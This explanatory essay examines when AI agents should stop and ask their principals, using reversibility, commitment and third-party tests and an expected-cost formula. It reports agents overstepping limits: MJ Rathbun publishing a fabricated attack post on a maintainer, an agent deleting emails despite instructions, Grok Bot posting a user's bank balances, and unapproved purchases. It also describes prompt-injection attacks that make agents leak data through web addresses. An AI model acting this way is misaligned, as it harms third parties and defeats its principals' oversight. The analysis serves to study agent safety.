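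Anti-spam laws offer two models for handling actions that reach people who never agreed to them. The United States has an opt-out rule. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a company can email advertising to strangers if it identifies itself honestly, gives them a working way to refuse further messages, and honours a refusal within ten business days. The European Union mostly has an opt-in rule. Under its ePrivacy Directive of 2002, a sender needs an individual's consent before emailing them marketing, although a business can advertise similar products to its existing customers if it gives them the chance to refuse.

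The opt-out rule lets every new sender send at least one message before the recipient can refuse. If 1,000 companies write to someone and all of them honour refusals, that person still receives 1,000 emails and has to refuse 1,000 times. Under the opt-in rule, the person receives none. The work of opting out therefore grows with the number of senders, and agents make it easier to become a sender.

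Requiring people to opt in also blocks messages they would have liked. Under such a rule, the chair-caning business would never have received the email it answered warmly. In 2026, Village agents were raising money for Doctors Without Borders under a rule against unsolicited outreach. Kozobarich found that they put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into reaching donors, partly because outreach was hard for them.

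Neither law would clearly have covered the email to Pike, since both deal with marketing and the email was a thank-you note. They are more useful as models for an agent's own rules. Both would allow the laptop complaint, because it comes from the shop's own customer and concerns something the shop sold. If the agent also emailed 50 strangers who had reviewed the same laptop to ask whether theirs had broken, an opt-out rule would allow it, but an opt-in rule would not, even if the principal approved all 50 emails.

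Some third parties publish rules on what AI agents may do. Pigweed's *AI usage* (2026) requires contributors to a software project to disclose any use of AI, and prohibits contributions by fully autonomous bots. It counts any interaction that outsiders can observe as a contribution, so the ban seems to include comments as well as code. An agent can read such a policy before acting, without taking up anyone's time. If the policy excludes the agent, permission from its principal doesn't lift the ban.

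### Information that came with conditions

Disclosure needs a different test, because the person affected may never receive a message. Under the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes between them. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

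Suppose the principal's sister emails him in confidence that she has cancer, and his agent can read the email because it has access to his mail. He then asks the agent to tell a colleague why he will miss Thursday's meeting, and the agent tells the colleague about his sister's diagnosis. The agent has given the information to a new recipient and so broken the terms on which she shared it.

The principal is the wrong person to ask whether the agent should mention his sister's diagnosis, though his answer would settle the matter if the diagnosis were his own. The agent can avoid the problem by writing that he has a family commitment. Leaving the detail out is better than asking for confirmation because it protects her and doesn't interrupt anyone.

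The theory also explains why information can be public without being open to every use. Programmers' email addresses appear in the records of their code changes so that other people can see who wrote what and ask about it. According to AI Digest's summary, the ".patch" method finds the address even when someone has hidden it on their profile. Hiding it is a fairly clear sign that the person doesn't want strangers to collect it for a thank-you campaign.

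A single polite question about the code is a harder case, since programmers do sometimes write to each other that way. Nissenbaum's test starts from existing norms, and people haven't yet agreed on many norms for agents. For new practices, she suggests asking whether they serve the purposes of the setting better or worse than the old ones. Answering questions about code helps a software project, while sorting through automated praise probably doesn't.

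Contextual integrity can't replace the other concerns about third parties. It doesn't measure the burden of reading a message, and it is little help when the information is false. Heifer's problem was that the agents had made up the endorsement, not that they had passed on a fact to the wrong people.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer in the earlier example, is a volunteer who helps look after matplotlib, a program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, offered the project a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code. He had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

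The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words about him. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as facts. The post attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice, and the agent linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code (Willison, 2026). In a follow-up, *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) listed next steps that included watching whether Shambaugh responded and perhaps appealing to the project's other maintainers. The agent also concluded that blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behaviour, so it treated permanence as an advantage.

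The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and claimed they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking, which in effect waived confirmation in advance.

Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. Activity records Shambaugh compiled show the post came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. That is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. If the operator did direct or approve the attack, the agent already had the approval it would have asked for, and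 that approval did not protect Shambaugh.

The operator could have deleted the post within minutes, but it stayed up even after the agent had published an apology, and the operator kept the agent running for six days. By then deletion would have achieved little, because some readers had already formed a view of Shambaugh. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked straight to its post, though he can't have seen a representative sample. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, but neither the agent nor its operator could have corrected the false quotations by restoring an earlier version of the blog.

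Disclosure that the author was an AI agent helped Shambaugh a little, because he didn't have to worry that an obsessive person might want to hurt him. It didn't help Pike, who received an email with a clear notice and was angry partly because a machine had sent it. A notice is also incomplete if it names only the model. The email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with running the experiment. A notice that named the operator and gave a working address would let the recipient complain to someone who could stop the agent.

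No notice or limit on volume would have made the post about Shambaugh acceptable, since a single post was enough to do the damage. The agent should have refused to publish it, whatever its operator wanted. It could still have publicly criticised matplotlib's policy on AI contributions, given the reasons for the policy accurately, and left out Shambaugh's personality and private life.

Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites. The instructions the operator released included a rule to behave decently and not to leak private information, but permitted everything else. They also included directions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The general rule to behave decently evidently wasn't enough to override those directions.

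### The last ticket

Almost every action affects somebody else. An agent that buys the last concert ticket or books a restaurant table keeps another person from getting it. If all such effects counted as third-party reach, nearly everything an agent did for its principal would be consequential, and the category would be useless.

One way to narrow down which effects on third parties matter is to count only directed effects, where the agent writes to a particular person, reveals something about them or makes a claim about them. The email to Pike, the sister's diagnosis and the post about Shambaugh all count. Buying the last ticket isn't directed at anyone, and the person who misses out also had no claim to it, because the seller had offered it to whoever paid first.

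The test works less well for things that people share. An agent might reserve tables at 12 restaurants so that its principal can choose one on the night. It hasn't singled out any diner, and each booking looks normal. But restaurants accept reservations on the understanding that people intend to come, and 11 of them will be left with an empty table. Similarly, the agent would have deprived some unknown beginner of a first contribution by taking the matplotlib task. That sounds like the last ticket, except that the maintainers had set the task aside for learners.

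For shared things, the agent also has to check that it is keeping to the terms on which others share them. A ticket seller's terms allow anyone to take the last ticket, but matplotlib's didn't allow an unsupervised agent to take the beginner's task. An agent can look up written terms, but it has to infer the rest, as with the restaurants, and may get them wrong. If everyone in a flat rearranges the shared folder as they like, the agent can move the laptop receipt without asking, but if a flatmate has left a note in the folder asking people not to move anything, it should ask that flatmate first.

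## Where do the three tests disagree?

Moving the laptop receipt out of a shared folder is easy to undo and doesn't commit the principal to anything, but it may leave a flatmate searching for it. An agent that asks only before irreversible or binding actions would move the receipt, while one that asks before affecting a third party would check first.

Comparing such cases is easier if each property becomes a test with a yes-or-no answer:

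- Under the reversibility test, the agent stops if nobody with the authority to do so can restore the earlier state or make up for the change at a small, known cost.
- Under the binding test, it stops if the action creates an obligation, or a commitment others may rely on, in the principal's name.
- Under the third-party test, it stops if the action contacts particular people who haven't invited that kind of contact, exposes something about them, or changes something they use.

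This version of the reversibility test is lenient, because an action passes if it can be refunded or corrected. A strict version would stop the agent whenever any cost or trace remained. The scores below also involve some judgement. An order and a complaint both make work for the shop's staff, but only the complaint counts as reaching a third party, because the shop advertises for orders.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Does it bind the principal? | Does it reach third parties? | Tests that stop it |
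|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the receipt | Nothing to undo | No | No | 0 |
| Edit the private notes file | Yes, from a saved version | No | No | 0 |
| Draft the complaint in private | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Send the complaint, offering to accept $200 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Order the refundable replacement | At a cost | Yes | No, the shop invites orders | 1 |
| Post the public review | Not once someone has read it | No | Yes | 2 |
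| Delete old emails to a 30-day bin | Yes, for 30 days | No | No | 0 |
| Move the receipt in a shared folder | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Draft the complaint in a shared document | Not once someone has read it | No | Yes | 2 |
| Schedule the complaint for tomorrow | Until it goes out | Yes, once sent | Yes, once sent | 3, unless someone cancels it |
| Send the complaint with a 30-second delay | For 30 seconds | Yes, once sent | Yes, once sent | 3, unless someone cancels it |
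| Send a friend a private message | No | Only if it promises something | Yes | 2 |
| Publish a post about someone, then delete it | Not once someone has read it | No | Yes | 2 |
| Invite 30 guests to a meeting | At a cost | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Push code to a private branch | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Push code to a shared branch | At a cost | No | Yes | 1 |
| Permanently delete the principal's only copy of a file | No | No | No | 1 |
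| Send the principal's personal data in a web address | No | No | No | 1 |
| Post the principal's bank balances in a company chat | No | No | No, it exposes only the principal | 1 |

Many of these scores depend on a detail that the name of the action leaves out.

### Drafts that other people can open

A draft passes all three tests as long as nobody else can open it. The agent can delete it, and it commits no one to anything until someone receives it.

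Writing the same draft in a shared document is riskier. Many document programs show edits immediately to everyone who has the page open, so a colleague might read "we should probably drop this supplier" before the agent replaces it with something milder. The agent can restore the earlier text from the version history, but the colleague will still have read the sentence. The same history that makes the edit reversible may also let other people find the sentence later.

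Who can open the document matters most, and the agent can usually check that without affecting anyone. If only the principal has access, the draft is private whatever the folder is called. If 20 people have access and the draft lists salaries, the agent should treat writing it as sending a message to all 20. Readers' expectations also matter. A team that takes meeting notes together expects to see half-finished sentences, and an agent that asked before typing each one would be a nuisance.

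### Messages that go out if nobody acts

Suppose the agent schedules the complaint to be sent at 9:00 tomorrow. Until then, it is a private text that the principal can delete. If nobody does anything, it goes out at 9:00 and fails all three tests, and the agent has no later step at which to ask the principal.

The agent should therefore apply the tests to what will happen if nobody intervenes. By that standard, scheduling a message counts as sending it. If the principal forgets about the message, "send at 9:00 unless I cancel" sends it, while "hold until I approve" does not.

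The same reasoning applies to an undo-send button. Suppose a mail service holds every outgoing message for 30 seconds and lets the sender cancel it. The service delays the message rather than recalling it, much as Gray's cash machine delays releasing the notes. The message is fully reversible during those 30 seconds, but the only one who knows about it may be the agent that just decided to send it.

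The delay helps only if someone who might object hears about the message and can cancel it in time. Two hours during the working day, with a notification on the principal's phone, might be enough, but thirty seconds at three in the morning is no help if the principal is asleep. A long enough delay would work much like a confirmation, except that silence would count as approval, which is more acceptable for a meeting reminder than for a letter of resignation.

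### Refundable orders

Ordering the replacement laptop binds the principal, but the principal can cancel. The lenient reversibility test therefore allows the agent to order it without asking, while the binding test does not. Which answer is better depends on how much expense or trouble cancelling would cause, and for whom.

Suppose the laptop costs €900, the principal has €1,000 in the bank, and €700 of rent is due on Friday. The rent payment fails even if the shop later gives a full refund. The principal also has to pack the laptop and take it to the post office, which the agent can't do. The shop may have to sell the opened laptop for €100 less than a new one. A principal who counted only the €15 return postage would think the mistake was cheap, but the shop bore most of the cost.

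So the shop wants the order, but the return burdens a third party. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a refund or delete function doesn't mean all of an action's consequences are limited.

Cancelling before the shop dispatches the laptop avoids most of these problems, though the bank may still hold the money for a few days. The principal can do this if the agent reports the order immediately, but probably not if the agent waits for a weekly summary. The price also matters relative to what the principal can spare, since buying a refundable €15 phone case is unlikely to leave them short for rent.

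An agent can be plainly wrong to make even a cheap, returnable purchase. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian-language article about agents' mistakes, describes a user who wanted help finding a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid for it with the refund from the first swimsuit and skipped the usual confirmation step. If she can return the second one too, the lenient reversibility test gives little reason to object to the order. The binding test does better because it distinguishes suggesting a swimsuit from buying one.

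Fortune reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each participant in a disputed purchase received. These records might help establish who made the mistake, but someone would still have to return the swimsuit.

### Private messages and deleted posts

A private message can easily be harder to take back than a public post, even though its much smaller audience may make it seem safer to send without asking. The recipient usually gets a notification and reads the message within hours, while a post on an account with 12 followers might go unread until the agent deletes it.

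People also put things in private messages that they would never publish. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a man who said that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace, a site for second-hand goods, and sent them to his home. Someone selling a sofa might advertise it to a whole city but give their address only to the person collecting it.

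An agent can also choose the wrong recipient, in which case a small audience offers little protection. Internal posts at Meta described Muse sending users chats that seemed meant for other people, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

For a private message, the agent needs to consider what the text reveals and whether this recipient should know it. Telling a friend who is waiting outside a cinema that the principal will be ten minutes late reveals almost nothing and saves the friend some worry. Adding that the principal has been held up at a cancer clinic reveals health information that the principal may not want the friend to have.

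Some recipients mind getting a message from an agent even when it reveals nothing. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, where many people connect ChatGPT to the chat program Slack. Brockman says people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression, although one might expect OpenAI's staff to be more tolerant of ChatGPT than most people. Because they object to who is asking, having the coworker approve the text first wouldn't help much, but the agent could give the coworker a draft to send personally.

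Whether deleting a public post fully undoes it depends on whether anyone read or copied it first. The agent can check for replies and perhaps a view count, but it can't detect screenshots. Deleting a bad post is still worthwhile because it prevents more people from finding it. How much harm remains depends on what early readers remember. If they remember a wrong figure for the laptop's battery life, the agent can post a correction and little harm remains. If they remember an accusation against a named employee, some may go on believing it. OpenAI gives a similar example of an agent's error, in which social media amplifies inaccurate and damaging information about a person.

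### Calendar invitations

Creating an event with no guests on the principal's own calendar passes all three tests. Adding 30 guests sends 30 messages. The guests also learn that the principal plans to be there at three o'clock on Thursday, and some may turn down other meetings as a result.

Cancelling the event restores the calendar but sends another 30 notifications. An agent that gets the time wrong, corrects it and then cancels has contacted everyone three times. Undoing an invitation therefore increases its effect on third parties, and an agent that relies on being able to cancel might bother people more than one that asks before inviting them.

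Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications, rating the action by whether someone can reverse the underlying change. That makes sense for moving a file in a folder that happens to email its members, but it doesn't fit a calendar invitation well, because the purpose of an invitation is to notify people. If the calendar can save an event without telling the guests, the agent can prepare everything and ask only before sending the invitations.

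### Private and shared branches

Pushing code means uploading it from a programmer's computer to a repository. If only the principal uses the branch, a push is little more than a backup, and the agent can remove it later. On a shared branch, colleagues may download the code within minutes and build on it. The agent can push a second change that reverses the first, but it can't restore the time a colleague has already spent hunting for a bug the agent introduced.

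The line therefore falls where other people or programs start to depend on the branch. Some teams use software that automatically installs whatever reaches the main branch, so a push can affect customers before any colleague reviews it. Waghmare and Sufi treat an edit to a private file as restorable if a copy was saved, but they don't accept the copy as an excuse for any automation that the edit triggers.

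Anyone can usually see a "private" branch in a public repository, even if only one person works on it. If the agent pushes a file containing a password, deleting the branch isn't enough, because someone may have already copied the password. The principal has to change it. Changing it soon enough makes up for the mistake but doesn't undo the disclosure.

### Permanently deleting the principal's own files

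Only the reversibility test stops an agent from permanently deleting the principal's files, yet this is one of the mistakes people fear most from an agent. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files.

A similar loss happened in Summer Yue's inbox. According to SmarterArticles, she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, and it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction.

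A permanent deletion can be harmless if another copy exists or nobody could want the file. An agent can be fairly sure that nobody wants a file it created a minute ago to hold intermediate results, but a file called "photo copy" may be the version the principal spent an evening editing. Other people sometimes have an interest in the principal's files too. If the agent deletes the only recording of a dead grandparent's voice, the rest of the family loses it as well, even though the deletion breaks no rule about contacting or exposing third parties.

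### Personal data in a web address

An agent can disclose information by opening a web page, even though this looks like reading, which changes nothing. The agent has to send the page's address to receive the page, and many websites include a visitor's search terms in the address. If the agent looks for a clinic using an address that contains the principal's name and diagnosis, the website receives both and may keep them in its logs.

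Whether a web request is a routine search or a disclosure depends on what its address contains and who runs the website. A search for "laptop repair" is routine. Sending the principal's medical diagnosis to a site they have never heard of fails the reversibility test because it can't be undone, though it doesn't commit anyone to anything. If the diagnosis is their sister's, the request also fails the third-party test.

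Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions that get an agent to reveal what it has read. Waghmare and Sufi tested possible safeguards on other researchers' recordings of agents, all of which used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 recordings of successful attacks, they could identify the action that achieved the attacker's goal. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have paused 18 of these actions. Their own rule would have paused all 29. It treats opening a web page as a possible disclosure once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

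All 11 extra cases depended on treating web visits this way. When Waghmare and Sufi counted the visits as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. Across 1,209 recordings without attacks, their rule would have asked only nine more questions than the simple rule (1,904 compared with 1,895). The result of 29 out of 29 is less impressive than it sounds, because they left out another 18 successful attacks that they couldn't link to a particular action. They also didn't rerun the agents to see what would have happened after a pause. The result still shows that an agent can do serious damage through a step that looks like reading.

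### Shane Mac's bank balances

In October 2026 Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, identifies the agent as Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's AI company. The agent posted a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's name in a channel for the company's executives, listing his card payments and the cost of building a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the agent replied that it was checking the channel and would delete the post if it was still up.

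The post committed Mac to nothing and exposed only him. His colleagues received it, but if that counted as reaching third parties, so would every routine post in the channel. The reversibility test gives the best reason to stop, because deleting the post could prevent more people from reading it but couldn't make the executives forget what they had already seen. The private audience may even have made things worse, since many people would rather strangers knew their bank balance than their colleagues did.

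Lost money is easier to restore than lost privacy. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User* (2026), Musk told someone in August who was considering connecting Grok Bot to a bank account that "we will make you whole" if it made a mistake. Musk's company could pay Mac for his embarrassment, but it couldn't make his finances private again.

A confirmation could have protected Mac, because he was both the person harmed and the person the agent would have asked. In the public attack that Shambaugh described, however, asking the operator would not have protected the target.

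It could have done so only if it had shown him where the post was going. InternetUA attributes the leak to a mix-up of chat names, while *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) connects it to several agents sharing one cloud computer. Both may be true. If the agent believed it was sending the audit to Mac alone, the action it intended passed all three tests, and a better test wouldn't have helped.

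xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes agents that sign in to the tools their users already have and come back only when something needs approval. An agent that decides for itself when to come back won't do so over a mistake it hasn't noticed. Separate software that looked up the real destination, and showed Mac the name of the executives' channel before anything appeared there, would have had a better chance.

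### Where each test fails alone

Used alone, each test allows at least one action that most principals would want to hear about first and blocks at least one that they would want the agent to take without asking.

| Test used alone | Wrongly permits | Wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility, lenient version | Spending the rent money on a returnable laptop | Permanently deleting a temporary file the agent has just created |
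| Binding | Posting Mac's bank balances | Accepting an invitation to a weekly meeting the principal has attended for a year |
| Third-party reach | Deleting the principal's only copy of a photograph | Telling a waiting friend that the principal is ten minutes late |

Exceptions could prevent most of the cases where a test wrongly makes the agent stop and ask. The binding test could exempt commitments the principal makes every week, the third-party test could exempt messages the recipient would obviously want, and the reversibility test could exempt files the agent made for its own use.

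Cases where a test wrongly permits an action are harder to fix. Redefining "commitment" can't make it cover Mac's bank balances, nor can any definition of a third party cover a photograph that only the principal cares about. The reversibility test is more flexible, because a strict version would stop the laptop order. But that version would also stop the order for a €15 phone case, since returning it by post takes time and money too. The strictest version would stop nearly everything, because every action takes some time that nobody can restore.

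### Stopping if any test is met

Combining the tests with "or", so that the agent asks if an action meets any of them, fixes all three wrong permissions, because each of those actions meets at least one test. Anthropic's sample instruction for programmers combines its own conditions the same way. The combined rule also keeps all three wrong stops, for the same reason. For example, the agent still has to ask before telling the friend that the principal is late, and if the principal is driving and can't answer, the friend has to keep waiting.

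This rule would stop 14 of the 19 actions in the first table. An agent doing ordinary work would stop much less often, because most of those actions were chosen because they are awkward cases. A programmer's agent might edit private files all day without taking any of them.

Some harmful actions would still be allowed. Landymore describes an agent that put four cartons of 18 eggs in Matt Smith's shopping basket. Eggs weren't on his list, but he checked out anyway and received all 72. Adding eggs to a basket is reversible, commits the buyer to nothing and affects nobody else. Smith made the binding purchase himself, so even a rule that stopped the agent before every purchase would not have protected him any further.

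A wrong figure in a private tax spreadsheet could do more damage in the same way. The principal can restore the old figure, but only after noticing the change. If the principal files the tax return first, the mistake has consequences outside the computer, even though nothing the agent did met any of the three tests.

### Stopping only if two tests are met

Requiring the agent to ask only when at least two tests are met seems like a reasonable compromise. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of answers. The "any test" rule lets the agent act without asking in only one of them, where every answer is no. The "two tests" rule lets it do so in four, because it also allows actions that are irreversible, are binding or affect third parties, as long as only one of these is true.

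Some of those additions are welcome, such as letting the agent move the receipt in the shared folder or order a returnable phone case without asking. But the agent could also delete the only copy of a photograph, send the principal's diagnosis to an unfamiliar website and post Mac's bank balances, because each of these triggers only the reversibility test. It would still have to ask before telling the friend about the ten-minute delay, because that message can't be recalled and reaches someone else.

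The rule gets these cases backwards because the tests aren't independent. Once somebody reads a message, it is both permanent and a matter for third parties, so the rule counts that one fact twice. It counts destroying a file only once, however valuable the file was. Two tests are stronger evidence than one only if they measure different things, as with a non-refundable ticket, where the principal owes the money and can't get it back.

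The outcome also depends heavily on how we score actions that take money or effort to undo. Under the strict version of the reversibility test, the phone case meets two tests instead of one, and so does pushing code to a shared branch. An agent's freedom to shop without asking would then depend on whether €5 of return postage means the earlier state hasn't been restored.

Waghmare and Sufi avoid double counting within their own scheme by rating an action by its worst effect, however many it has. Doing the same across all three properties would require a way to compare them, such as a single scale for both a lost photograph and a €900 debt. The tests provide no such scale. They give a €15 phone case the same score as a €900 laptop, and one blurred photograph the same score as ten years of family pictures.

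## When is it worth stopping to ask?

A question is worth asking when the mistakes it would prevent do more harm, on average, than the interruption. To judge this, an agent needs rough estimates of the size and probability of each harm, which the three yes-or-no tests leave out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces this approach to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh benefits and drawbacks when choosing between acting and consulting its user.

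### A rule for a single action

Six quantities matter when an agent is about to act:

- *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- *d* is the chance that someone notices the mistake in time to undo it.
- *r* is the cost of undoing it, plus any residue.
- *L* is the loss if the mistake stands.
- *q* is the chance that the principal catches the mistake when asked.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

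If the agent has made a mistake, someone notices in time with probability *d*, and the loss is *r*. Otherwise the loss is *L*. The average loss from a mistake is therefore *H* = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*.

An agent that acts without asking has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. An agent that asks always pays *c*, and the mistake gets through only if the principal misses it, so its expected cost is *c* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *H*. Asking is cheaper when

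*q* × *p* × (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*) > *c*

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. The table below uses illustrative figures, with *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.8 and *c* = $0.50 throughout.

| Action | *d* | *r* | *L* | Average cost of a mistake | Loss prevented by asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 0.9 | $1 | $20 | $2.90 | $0.116 | Act |
| Order a returnable $15 phone case | 0.8 | $5 | $15 | $7.00 | $0.28 | Act |
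| Send an email | 0.1 | $0 | $200 | $180.00 | $7.20 | Ask |
| Order a returnable $900 laptop | 0.8 | $15 | $900 | $192.00 | $7.68 | Ask |

For the email, *d* is low because somebody has to notice the mistake before the message goes out, and *r* is zero because cancelling an unsent message costs nothing. The phone case and the laptop got the same scores on the three tests, but this calculation gives them different results. The principal can return the laptop, but in this example there is a one-in-five chance that they notice the mistake too late and are left with a $900 machine they didn't want.

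With these values of *p*, *q* and *c*, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $12.50 on average, since 0.50 / (0.8 × 0.05) = 12.50. This threshold makes the rule easier to use for things that are hard to price. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it is different in kind from losing money. Losing the only recording of a dead grandparent's voice is also different in kind, but the agent can apply the rule by recognising that this loss would be worse than losing $12.50.

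The chance of a mistake depends on the agent and the instruction as well as the action. For the email, asking is worthwhile unless fewer than one message in 288 would be unwanted. An agent told "send exactly this text to Sam" might be that reliable, but one told to "deal with this laptop" probably wouldn't be.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots that diagnose their own failures, and allows for the person's answer being vague or wrong. In its example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Asking carries a penalty of 3 in this example, and the robot should ask if its accuracy is below 59%. If the penalty is 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

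### Whose losses count?

The rule counts harm to third parties only if *L* includes it. Suppose the agent is about to tell the principal's colleague that the principal's sister has cancer. If the principal didn't want that, he might face an awkward conversation, a loss we could value at $5, while his sister might lose something worth $500 to her. With *d* = 0 and the other figures unchanged, asking prevents an average loss of $0.20 if *L* includes only his loss and $20.20 if it includes hers too.

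Adding her loss to *L* solves only part of the problem, because *p* and *q* also depend on the principal. When Claude Opus wrote to Rob Pike, the organisers had asked for that sort of message, so *p* was close to zero from their point of view.

Some principals supervise an agent more closely when its work affects other people. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai lets Claude Code write all his code without approving each step. But when it reviews a colleague's proposed change on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

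### What a question costs

Wang and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the notification interrupts the person, answering takes time, and the task may stand still until the answer arrives. The agent can reduce this delay by asking early, while it still has other work to do, such as comparing laptop prices. If it saves its question until everything else is finished, the task stands still for as long as the person takes to answer.

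The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. If it doesn't know which delivery address to use, it could look at earlier orders. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there, so at some point the agent should stop looking and ask. Searching works for facts and recorded preferences, but the agent can't learn from a past order whether the principal wants to buy a laptop today.

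Asking has a greater downside when several agents work for the same person, because each question may delay the answer to another. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of ranking questions that considers each agent separately is always best. Their own method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules in simulations. However, they assume that people always answer correctly, so their model leaves out careless approval.

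Asking can save time even when every mistake is easy to undo. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In one condition, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped at points chosen using a model that balanced time spent checking against time spent finding and redoing mistakes. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them.

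The extra checks helped mostly with early mistakes, where they cut the time taken by about 29%. For late mistakes, they increased it by 4.5%. This makes sense because an early error spoils everything the agent builds on it, so *r* grows with each further step. An agent that renames one file wrongly can fix it in a second, but if it then updates 40 documents to match, someone has to correct those as well.

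Zhou and colleagues count only time as a downside, so the risk that an email will damage a friendship can't affect where their model places checks. They suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Waiting for information

Sometimes the principal can't give a useful answer yet. Suppose an agent can book a non-refundable hotel room for $200, but the principal won't know until tomorrow whether their meeting will go ahead. There is a 70% chance that it will, in which case the room is worth $300 to them. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

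If the agent books today, the expected gain is 0.7 × $300 − $200 = $10. If it waits until tomorrow and books only if the meeting is on, the expected gain is 0.7 × $100 = $70, which is $60 more.

Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry both developed the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein describes it, is a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to loggers. If the authorities preserve the forest now, they can still allow logging later, but once it is logged, they can no longer choose to preserve it. They should therefore count the loss of that later choice against logging.

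Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula:

option value = E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]}

Here θ is the unknown fact, *B*(1, θ) is the later benefit of committing, *B*(0, θ) is the later benefit of not committing, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is the average benefit to someone who learns θ before choosing, and the second is the average benefit to someone who has to choose knowing only the averages. In the hotel example, the terms are $70 and $10.

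The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. It would be zero if the principal learned nothing by tomorrow. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. The agent would also have no reason to wait if the hotel allowed free cancellation, since it could book today and cancel tomorrow.

The $60 is the expected loss from a 30% chance of wasting $200. The rule for asking gives the same figure with *p* = 0.3, *L* = $200, *d* = 0 and *q* = 1. Asking and waiting can therefore protect against the same loss, and the agent should choose whichever will produce the information. Asking "Shall I book?" today would interrupt the principal without giving the agent any new information.

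### Delay can be irreversible too

The hotel might raise its price overnight. If the room costs $290 tomorrow, waiting gives an expected gain of only 0.7 × $10 = $7, so the agent should book today after all. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states the general condition that an investor should commit only when deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

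Sunstein objects that both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. Burning coal adds greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries, but a country that builds cleaner power stations can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how closely balanced the choice between acting and waiting can be. In a hypothetical example, a government can spend $2 billion now to stop a pollutant, or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. If 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, acting now has an opportunity cost of $1.330 billion and a benefit of $1.243 billion, so the government should wait. If only 1% disappears each year, the damage lasts longer and the benefit of the same spending rises to $1.492 billion, so the government should act.

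A missed deadline does the same for an agent. Suppose the shop will refund $300 if it receives an email by five o'clock, and the principal is on a flight until eight. There is a 95% chance that they want the email sent, so waiting for approval would lose an average of $285. This loss is part of *c*, and it far exceeds the $7.20 that asking would save. The agent should send the email, unless the principal has told it not to. If the principal is only in a meeting until four, the agent should ask and wait.

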